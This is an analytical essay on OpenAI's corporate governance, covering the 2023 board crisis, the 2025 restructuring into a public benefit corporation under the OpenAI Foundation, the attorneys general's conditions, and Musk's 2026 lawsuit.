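On the morning of 17 November the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair) and Ilya Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. Sutskever and the three outsiders formed a majority, and at noon they told Altman on a video call that they had removed him as chief executive and as a director.

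No investor could veto the board's decision to remove Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had a 49% stake in the for-profit company, learned of it only minutes before the public did. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job.

Fried and Reiter reconstruct the next few days from press reports. Brockman resigned, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not include letting the company collapse. One of them answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The answer was legally respectable, because the directors owed their duties to a charity's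 purpose and investors had signed a clause that ranked the mission above profit, but it was unlikely to win over the staff.

On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned.

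The board gave in on 22 November. D'Angelo was the only director who stayed, two new directors joined him, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman returned to the board the following March.

### What the directors said under oath

Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in May 2026, complicates early accounts of a struggle between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared a catastrophe. Toner said there was "no one single cause", according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley testified that smaller interactions over the years had made her doubt whether she could trust him, Courthouse News reported.

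Before the dismissal, Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He had also spent months collecting evidence, Gold and Delouya (2026) reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*.

*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She testified that she did not believe him. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews cannot tell whether the company is following its mission. They would have a reason to replace him even if they had no objection to any particular product.

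The former directors have an interest in justifying what they did, and Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. But the testimony makes the board's public explanation look even worse, because the directors had months of evidence and gave the staff only a sentence about candor. Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board gave him little justification beyond the complaint about candor, according to Quartz (2026).

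### Legal control and everything else

OpenAI's documents worked as their drafters intended. No investor outvoted the directors, and no court ordered them to reinstate Altman. The directors could have kept their seats and run what remained of the company.

| Party | Formal say over who ran OpenAI | What it could do anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | None | Hire the staff; withhold computing power |
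| Other investors | None | Refuse to buy employees' shares or provide more money |
| Employees | None | Leave together |
| Altman | One of six board votes | Take colleagues with him |

Employees had a lot of money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors, who began to pull out and considered valuing the company's equity at zero, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review. After Altman's return, Thrive Capital bought employees' shares in a sale that closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. (The note calls this a gain of nearly 300%, but it is about 176%.) Ignoring dilution, a stake worth $1 million at the old valuation was worth about $2.8 million at the new one, and it might have been worth nothing if the company had collapsed.

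Some employees had motives besides money for signing the letter. A former employee named Campbell told the jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. This account comes from a press report reposted by the website Sarkari Forms, so it deserves some caution, but it fits with other testimony. Murati also signed, and she has since testified that Altman was deceptive and created chaos, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Someone who distrusted Altman but expected nearly everyone else to leave could have signed because they preferred a company with Altman to one without its staff.

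The same reasoning could persuade a director who cared only about the public. Suppose the directors of the invented company dismiss their chief executive to stop the release of the model, which has a 1% risk of causing a $2 trillion disaster, or an expected damage of $20 billion. The staff then threaten to join a supplier, where there is a 90% chance that they will rebuild and release the model. If the supplier tests less carefully and the risk rises to 1.2%, the expected damage is $21.6 billion. Giving in would then be better for the public, even though the directors had been right about the chief executive.

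According to Board Agenda (2023), the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argued within weeks of the crisis that a company serious about a social purpose has to constrain its executives as well as its investors. OpenAI's documents had dealt thoroughly with investors. They also gave the board the power to dismiss an executive, but they could not prevent his colleagues from leaving in response.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

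Tallarita also thought that creative governance would struggle to contain the profit motive. Fried and Reiter worry instead that OpenAI's directors did too much. They argue that mission guardians can cause "double trouble" by harming investors and also achieving the opposite of what the guardians wanted. A mission such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for a company to reward guardians for fulfilling it, and investors can't dismiss them for getting it wrong, so nothing reliably corrects a bad decision before it does damage.

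Their main precedent is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an 11-member board with nine independent directors, who chose their own colleagues and successors and were responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The directors say they persuaded Unilever not to close a Vermont factory in 2008.

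On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The independent directors objected to sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law barred the licensee from excluding only those territories, so the decision meant leaving Israel altogether. Unilever opposed the decision. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the company lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion.

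In June 2022 Unilever gave the licensee, whose contract was about to expire, the rights he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors, whose actions had led to this permanent arrangement, sued Unilever in July, settled in December and sued again in 2024. Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which it finished spinning off in December 2025.

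Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman stayed, and most of the directors lost their seats. Sutskever and Murati, whom the press had described as among the most safety-minded people there, eventually left to start competing companies. Gioino notes that neither set up guardians of this kind at their new company. Fried told her that the result was the opposite of what the directors had wanted, though he was not calling them bad people or saying they had done the wrong thing.

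### How much two failures can prove

The losses at Unilever are the weakest part of the evidence. Unilever published disappointing results at about the time of the announcement, and Fried and Reiter's source for the fall in its share price is a news report whose headline attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. The states' sales were also small for a company worth about $150 billion. New York's fund sold $111 million of stock, and Gioino puts all the states' sales at almost $1 billion, or less than 1% of the company.

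Unilever's chief executive announced in September 2022 that he would retire, but news coverage linked this to a debacle involving the drug company GSK and to the arrival of Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into underperforming companies and pushes for changes. Peltz had also advised him to end the boycott. The dispute must have hurt Unilever through lawsuits, bad publicity and demands on managers' time, but nobody has shown that it cost the company $10 billion, let alone $26 billion.

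The crisis badly scared OpenAI's investors, but those who kept their stakes did very well. The company's February 2024 valuation was nearly three times the previous year's. Fried and Reiter usually write "harmed or endangered", but only "endangered" clearly applies in OpenAI's case.

Whether the directors also damaged safety depends on what would have happened if they had not dismissed Altman. Sutskever had been unhappy with Altman for about a year before the dismissal, and Murati distrusted him, so both might have left anyway. Their departures are an imperfect measure of safety because they don't show how carefully OpenAI tested its next models.

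The crisis may not be a good example of guardians sacrificing profit. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened under ordinary directors. But directors elected by investors might also dismiss a chief executive who they thought was misleading them, although they would probably have called Microsoft first. OpenAI's board gave its largest investor a few minutes' notice, presented no evidence to the staff and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. A better-prepared board with the same legal powers might have won the dispute.

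The sample is also tiny. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. They exclude Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, because the bodies that control those companies need the profits, and Patagonia, because it has no outside investors. The exclusions are sensible, but the remaining sample contains only two crises in roughly thirty company-years. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well indefinitely elsewhere. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

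Even the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's were less secure than they looked. As the company left Unilever, its new parent imposed a nine-year term limit that removed the chair and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

These objections still leave a narrower claim, that people whom nobody can dismiss may badly misjudge what they can achieve, as both boards did. That is a good reason to ask guardians to plan, consult and explain themselves, but a weaker reason to give investors the power to remove them.

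### Would a failsafe have helped?

Fried and Reiter prefer that remedy. They think Anthropic's failsafe makes a similar crisis much less likely, because trustees who know that stockholders can remove them will avoid provoking nearly all the stockholders at once. If the trustees go too far anyway, stockholders can end the arrangement before it destroys the company.

Fried and Reiter admit that trustees who fear removal are more likely to do too little. They think a failsafe substantially weakens guardians' ability to protect society. But they also think stockholders would probably not use it if humanity were really in danger, because some would not want to and others would fear public criticism or government intervention.

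That assumes people will agree on when humanity is in danger. If testers disagree about the risk, as they did at the invented company, stockholders who stand to gain from the release can sincerely believe the lower estimate and conclude that the cautious directors are being unreasonable. Fried and Reiter expect stockholders to use the failsafe in this situation, which is also when the public most needs the directors to hold firm.

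The failsafe may also protect investors less than they hope. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that founders willing to give up returns could withhold votes it requires.

OpenAI's employees did what a failsafe would have done, removing most of the board in less than a week without a vote or a threshold to meet. A written failsafe might still have helped the directors by making clear in advance that they needed support. It could not have protected them from the staff, and it would not protect Anthropic's trustees from Anthropic's staff. Fried told Gioino that the arrangement was untested, and that other companies might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

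### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of public companies to lose their social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift." Suppose a bidder plans to make a clean company dirty and offers shareholders 20% more than the market price. Someone who owns one share in a million knows that her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible and sells. Other shareholders reason the same way. Directors who expect such a bid may make the company dirtier themselves, to raise the share price and keep the bidder away.

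*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory to private companies, where no such bidder threatens the board. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic limited the power of ordinary shareholders, who can do little more than vote, sue or sell. The greater danger, it argues, comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who own a share of future profits and also provide something the company cannot replace. Microsoft was both an investor and the source of OpenAI's computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

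Equity also changes what employees want. An engineer on a fixed salary gains little from a risky release and could lose her job if it goes wrong. If she also holds shares, she has the same reason as an investor to take the risk. AI engineers can also find new jobs easily, which removes much of their reason to be careful.

The note describes its account of the crisis as speculative, and Campbell's testimony shows that equity does not explain every signature. But the note's argument does not depend on employees being greedy, because people with mixed motives can still leave together, and a board that cannot replace them has to listen to them.

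Both accounts treat the threatened walkout as decisive and expect commercial pressure to weaken a mission. But Fried and Reiter think nobody could restrain OpenAI's board, so they favor giving investors a way to do so. According to the note, people with a financial interest could already overpower the board, so such a failsafe would give more power to the side that won. The evidence from November 2023 supports Fried and Reiter on how the crisis began, since nothing forced the directors to find out how much support they had before they acted, but the note better explains how the crisis ended.

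Its remedies involve pay. Employees could receive more shares if the company met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But somebody would have to measure safety, and a board that had already drifted would be a poor choice for that job. Such shares also usually pay out after about three years, while some dangers might take decades to appear.

The company could instead pay its staff in cash and raise the money by selling unusual bonds. One kind would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would pay low interest but turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, which would dilute everyone who had pushed them to do it. Either would give employees and investors a financial reason to protect the mission. It would be difficult to find enough lenders willing to accept such terms, and OpenAI was already arguing that donations and capped profits could not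 cover the cost of developing AGI.

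## OpenAI's investors and the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI chose ordinary shares instead because investors wanted them in return for more money. OpenAI had warned all of its investors that it owed them no profit, but the warning applied to money they had already put in. They had no obligation to invest again, so they broke no promise by asking for better terms, and OpenAI needed far more money than it had raised.

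### The conditions on new money

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes, the round was contingent on OpenAI overhauling its corporate structure and removing the profit cap within two years. The usual account adds that the investment would otherwise have become debt, but this is less well established because it is not in the Reuters passage.

Debt would have been an awkward penalty for a company that ranked its mission above profit, because a lender has a right to repayment whatever the mission requires, whereas OpenAI's investors had agreed that they might receive nothing. If the invented company holds back its risky model, it is $3 billion short of what it owes its supplier, and it would be $9.6 billion short if it also had to repay $6.6 billion that year. If it released the model and nothing went wrong, it could pay everyone and have $400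 million left.

SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, seems to have set a similar condition. Relying on a May 2025 Reuters report, Fried and Reiter write that OpenAI changed its form apparently at least in part because SoftBank had made new funding conditional on a for-profit corporation without a cap. The timing fits, since SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to the news site Bizz Buzz. That doesn't show how much SoftBank would have withheld if OpenAI had kept the caps.

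Weiss explains that in an ordinary startup, the lead investor in each large round usually gets a board seat, and investors can often veto major decisions. OpenAI's investors had no such powers over its managers, so their main source of influence was the next funding round. As reported, neither condition specifically required OpenAI to end the nonprofit's control, though OpenAI's first proposal would have done so.

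### From the first proposal to the final one

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan emerged. On 27 December OpenAI published its proposal for "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares and fewer unusual terms. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business. The nonprofit would own a significant minority of the shares and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

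Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the proposal gave the nonprofit no explicit role in AI safety. The attorneys general would have supervised just a minority stockholder, and only stockholders could have sued if the PBC had ignored the mission.

In April 2025 Not For Private Gain sent *An Open Letter* to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, with three Nobel laureates among the signatories. The group asked them to make OpenAI explain why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles in 2024. Page Hedley, who co-wrote the letter, told a Lawfare podcast that guarding against this kind of moment was "the whole point of those safeguards". The consumer group Public Citizen was more critical of the existing arrangement, arguing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had been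 functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, whatever control the nonprofit formally held.

On 5 May 2025, OpenAI changed course and said the nonprofit would keep control. It attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general, Lawfare reported. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit caps. In a letter that Latsonas quotes, Altman told employees that OpenAI was moving to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock", and called this a change of structure rather than a sale. The nonprofit would also hold stock, exchanging its right to all profits above the caps for the same kind of shares as Microsoft's.

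Critics thought the revised plan kept the nonprofit's control in name only. In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain noted that directors would by default no longer have to put the mission above profit. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who worked on the letters, said in 80,000 Hours' *Don’t believe OpenAI’s “nonprofit” spin (emergency pod with Tyler Whitmer)* that in more than ten years there had been no reported case of a stockholder successfully suing to enforce a Delaware PBC's mission. The nonprofit could choose the directors, but they would be legally required to balance the mission with profit, and the attorneys general could do little about how they did so.

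The attorneys general negotiated over these gaps until the autumn. OpenAI and California reached their agreement on 27 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring the next day.

| | Structure from 2019 | Proposal of December 2024 | Structure from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the mission | Above profit | At best, balanced with profit | The only consideration on safety and security; balanced with profit elsewhere |
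| Control | The nonprofit managed the business | The nonprofit would be a minority stockholder | The nonprofit appoints all directors and can block safety decisions and some transactions |
| Return caps | Yes | Not mentioned; OpenAI confirmed their removal in May 2025 | None |
| Nonprofit's share | About 2%, plus everything above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
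| Who could enforce the mission | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit | Stockholders | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit and the new agreements; stockholders |

The final structure separates ownership from control. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special Class N stock that lets it appoint every director of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Others own 74% of the shares, which Fortune (2026) wrongly described as the nonprofit having "ceded 74% control".

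### Which decisions must put the mission first

OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation states that the company's public benefit is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. On "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", directors must consider only this mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In all other decisions, they have the ordinary balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors.

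The new rule is stricter than ranking the mission above profit, which would still let directors count profit as a lesser reason to release a model. Under the rule, the hypothetical company's directors could give no weight to the $10 billion it expects from its risky model. If they held the model back for the sake of the mission, the certificate would also protect them from any claim that they had breached their duty to investors.

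In some ways the rule is better drafted than the warning it replaced, because it names the people who owe the duty and appears in a public document. Nearly a year after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) still called the rule the most important concession the attorneys general had won.

The certificate does not list which decisions count as safety and security decisions. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) partly clarifies this by applying the rule to "all actions and decisions" of the members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and to the company board's decisions on the same matters. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, so a decision to release a model clearly counts.

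In less obvious cases, the company's directors will usually be the first to classify a decision, because they have to know which rule to apply. The committee can bring a matter under the stricter rule by acting on it. If California's attorney general disagrees with the company about what the agreement covers, a court in San Francisco can decide. But the committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain asked for it a year later.

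Fried and Reiter expect the rule to have a wide reach because many AI projects raise questions of safety or security. Its reach depends, however, on how directors describe their decisions. A company that campaigned against a testing law, for example, could call this a safety matter or ordinary business. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying. The budget for safety testing is another hard case because it competes with other uses of the same money and computers.

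Decisions that clearly fall outside the rule may matter just as much. If the hypothetical company had OpenAI's certificate, its directors would have to ignore profit when deciding whether to release the model. But they could have considered profit a year earlier, when they signed the $5 billion supply contract that made delaying the release so hard.

Directors also have to interpret the mission, which used to refer to "safe" AGI but no longer includes that adjective. The certificate adds that the company "may also" support efforts to develop the technology safely. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. A director who considered only the mission could therefore still approve a risky release because it might lead to new medicines or bring in revenue that OpenAI needs to finish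 AGI. The rule against considering investors' financial interests may not stop her from treating money as a means to the mission.

The OpenAI Charter partly makes up for this. The attorneys general required the company to follow the Charter's principles, which include long-term safety and a promise that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Not For Private Gain welcomed this requirement but warned that the promise would have to be in the certificate of incorporation to be legally binding.

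### The attorneys general's conditions

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, then issued a statement that she would not object to the restructuring on the agreed conditions. California's conditions are in a signed agreement that neither side can end without the other's written consent. Not For Private Gain counted 20 requirements in the two documents, many of which overlap.

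| Subject | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The Foundation appoints them all and can remove them | Applies while the Foundation holds its Class N stock, which it may choose to give up |
| Mission | The company cannot change it without the Foundation's approval; California gets 21 days' notice | Notice gives the attorney general time to act but no automatic veto |
| Models | The Foundation's committee can halt a release | The conditions bar only its chair from the company's board |
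| Independence | Most of the company's directors must be independent | The company's board decides who is independent |
| Reporting | The company must report publicly on its mission every year | The company writes the report |
| Resources | The Foundation can use the company's research, models and staff without charge | The requests must be reasonable and serve the mission |

According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so it can block a model that OpenAI's own safety policy allows. For example, if a company's policy allowed the release of any model with less than a 2% risk of disaster, a committee with this power could still stop a model with a 1% risk. California also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and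 security.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors, along with anything else they receive about safety. This access gives him an advantage over a trustee who has to work out what information to request. But Not For Private Gain doubted that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees, and urged the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts.

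State oversight is also easier now. Senior company executives must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The agreement also lets California hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review four kinds of change that require advance notice. These are a change of control, a new mission for the company, weaker rights for the Foundation's special stock, and a move of either headquarters out of California. A dangerous release is not among them, so the attorney general might not learn of one until after it happens.

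### What replaced the caps

After the restructuring, Microsoft owned 27% of OpenAI Group, the Foundation 26%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The reported values of the two largest stakes imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Claims Journal (2026) cautions that such figures are estimates, since OpenAI had no stock-market price.

Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion, according to Fortune, and its new stake in ordinary shares was worth about $135 billion on paper. Under its original caps it could have received at most $92 billion, or $104 billion if the cap on its 2023 investment had risen once by 20%. However, the estimated value of a stake can fall, and Microsoft gave up other rights in the deal.

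The nonprofit's exchange is harder to judge. Under the simplified version of the old terms used earlier, it would have received 2% of profits until outside investors had taken $261 billion, and all profits after that. The table compares those terms with a plain 26% share. It leaves out employees' claims on the old profits and any new shares that reduce the Foundation's percentage.

| OpenAI's lifetime profits | Nonprofit under the old terms | Nonprofit with 26% |
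|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $26 billion |
| $266 billion | $5 billion | $69 billion |
| $353 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion |
| $1 trillion | $739 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than it would have with the caps if OpenAI earns less than about $353 billion over its lifetime, and worse if OpenAI earns more. If rising caps had let outside investors take $350 billion first, that threshold would be about $473 billion. The restructuring therefore gave the nonprofit more money in ordinary outcomes but much less in the extreme outcome for which OpenAI created the caps, where AGI makes a company's owners extremely rich.

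The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to an undisclosed number of additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain said it would be good if the stake and warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights, but called this unlikely. This was a guess, because OpenAI had never published the details of the caps.

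A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of almost 17% a year. If the shares were at nine times their original value near the deadline, a successful release could bring the Foundation a large amount of stock, while a delay could leave it with none. Not For Private Gain warned that this would bias the Safety and Security Committee toward faster releases. The ordinary shares have a similar but weaker effect. A release that added $10 billion to profits would be worth $2.6 billion to the Foundation, compared with $200 million under the old terms before investors reached their caps. The committee's members would not receive the money themselves, but they help run a charity that has promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

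### Microsoft's exclusion from AGI

Microsoft's licence had given the mission priority in another way. In OpenAI's words, quoted by Weiss, AGI was "explicitly carved out of all commercial and IP licensing agreements" between the two companies. Microsoft could use OpenAI's earlier technology, but the nonprofit would govern AGI once it arrived. Altman described this arrangement to the Senate in 2023.

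In one respect, the exclusion was stronger than a clause ranking the mission above profit, because Microsoft had no claim to AGI to weigh against the mission. The nonprofit could have refused to sell AGI to anyone without breaching its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor.

But Microsoft's licence excluded only AGI, so it would cover a model that fell short of OpenAI's definition and could still help somebody cause a catastrophe. The two companies also had opposing financial interests in the definition, because Microsoft stood to lose access to any system that OpenAI said was AGI.

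Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring. It agreed to the plan on 28 October 2025 in exchange for changes to the partnership and its $135 billion stake, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. Not For Private Gain reports that the revised terms no longer kept AGI from Microsoft. The Foundation can still stop a release on safety grounds and replace the company's directors, but it has no separate right to govern AGI.

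The exclusion protected the public, but it was part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, so the two companies could agree to drop it. The attorneys general's conditions did not restore it. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Whitmer calls this a "poignant loss", although he regarded the final deal as much better than the original proposal. Not For Private Gain, which used the same phrase, conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI might have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of a stock-market listing.

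### Easier money and overlapping boards

Supporters of the restructuring mostly argue that OpenAI could not have raised enough money without it. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that nonprofit status had made it difficult to raise capital and pay employees in shares. He expected the new form to make it easier to go public. Marcus Wolter, a corporate lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s New Corporate Structure Sets Up a Tangled Legal Future, Experts Say*, also thought raising capital would be easier. SoftBank's investment suggests they were right. For the public, the better argument for the restructuring is that the nonprofit kept its power over directors and that OpenAI made enforceable promises to two states.

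The overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors. At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also became directors of the company. Using the power would therefore mainly have meant removing themselves. OpenAI wanted "to avoid fragmented governance", and shared directors know what the company is doing. But they must keep their two roles separate. On matters other than safety and security, they may weigh profit as company directors, but as Foundation directors they owe their loyalty to the charity.

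The attorneys general recognized the problem of directors serving on both the Foundation's and the company's boards. California required a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, and annual training for everyone on both boards. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training. Two directors serving only on the Foundation's board would still be a small minority of the eight.

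The Foundation's control can also protect managers. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain argues that if the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power to choose the company's board would chiefly strengthen them against large stockholders such as Microsoft.

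Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote, Microsoft holds about 36% of those votes, enough to block a removal but far too few to force one. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that stockholders could use this power against directors who care too much about the mission. Fried and Reiter think the power has little effect, because the Foundation chooses the replacements. They are probably right about the board as a whole, though the threat of removal might still influence an individual director who wants to keep her seat.

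The two groups also disagree about how much changed. Fried and Reiter consider the new structure very similar to the old one, since self-appointed directors can still sacrifice investors' profits. Not For Private Gain calls it a significant downgrade from direct control of the business. Both views can be right, because directors may still put the mission first in almost every decision, but the company's directors no longer have to outside safety and security.

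### Whether the safeguards respond to the right events

Goldblatt accepts that the safeguards create "real friction" but thinks they respond to the wrong events. In the abstract that LexBlog published, he lists three dangers they would miss. Commercial pressure can build for years without reaching a formal checkpoint. A government can compel a company in ways no private board could resist. And an executive can act without going through the board.

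California's list of changes that require notice supports the first part of his argument, because it includes a new mission or a move out of the state but not a rushed product schedule or another huge computing contract. His claim fits model releases less well, because the committee has the right to approve them. That right would be ineffective if executives concealed a release from the committee, and Murati's testimony that Altman misled her about a safety review gives some reason to worry that they could.

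Goldblatt also objects to the usual charter terms that spare directors from paying damages for careless mistakes. He argues that in a company meant to serve a mission, these terms protect the decisions that most need scrutiny. For example, directors who approved a release after barely reading the testers' report might owe nothing. He adds that because OpenAI's mission is so diffuse and its profit motive is legitimate, a court has no benchmark for judging how well directors balanced the two.

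As a test, Goldblatt compares how the two companies responded to the US Defense Department in February 2026. Anthropic, which has the thinner structure, resisted the government's demands, while OpenAI did not visibly resist. He concludes that the conviction of a company's leaders mattered more than its corporate form. This is weak evidence about investors, because the pressure came from a government and OpenAI's leaders may have disagreed with Anthropic's. Goldblatt also concludes, more modestly and more plausibly, that a structure can't prevent failure but can make it visible so that outsiders can respond.

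Weiss is skeptical for different reasons. He uses the term "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide a startup's control and profits to put the public interest first. He argues that they are worthwhile only if they change what companies do and if their safety benefits to society outweigh the lost innovation. He doubts that they meet either condition. Outsiders on a board may have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but also know less about the technology, so they can miss a danger that an insider would notice.

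The end of the caps on investors' returns is good evidence for Weiss's view that whoever supplies the next round of money has influence that voting rules don't show. The restructuring fits less well with his worry that unusual governance scares investors away, since SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in a company whose directors must ignore profit on questions of safety. Weiss allows for such exceptions, because he thinks a few elite startups can bear burdens that would ruin an average one.

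He advises policymakers to look past formal structures and ask who really has power. In 2025 the attorneys general had considerable power because OpenAI needed their approval to give investors the shares they wanted, and every month of negotiation delayed those shares. OpenAI got that approval in October 2025, and an attorney general who thinks the company has broken its promises may now have to go to court.

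## Lawsuits and costly decisions, January to November 2026

Elon Musk, unlike the attorneys general, had not settled with OpenAI. He had sued in August 2024 and wanted a federal court in California to undo the restructuring. He also sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from the leadership, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The three-week trial gave the court a chance to rule on how far OpenAI's mission outranks profit.

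### What OpenAI told donors and investors

Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They were breach of charitable trust (misusing property given for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

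OpenAI's early statements helped Musk's case, and Latsonas collects several of them. In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman suggested that a nonprofit would be a better home for powerful AI than Google. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation from that year ruled out private gain and "irrevocably dedicated" its property to safe AI research. In 2017 Altman told an interviewer that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years according to most reports, or about $44 million according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

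OpenAI's lawyers answered that no binding agreement had required the company to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI cost too much to develop without investors, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Musk had also tried to take control of a for-profit version in 2017.

From 2019 OpenAI told investors that its mission came before their profits, but it had earlier told donors that nobody would receive any profits. A donor such as Musk, who had never agreed to the investors' terms, could object to OpenAI having investors at all. The warning to investors might still have helped OpenAI as evidence that it kept the charity's purpose first when it took their money. The later removal of the caps on investors' returns would have helped Musk, but the jury did not have to weigh either piece of evidence.

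### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours and did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He argued that he did not understand the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. The jury found that he had known about the company's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he sued (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*).

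The verdict was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have disagreed with it. She accepted it the same day and said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026).

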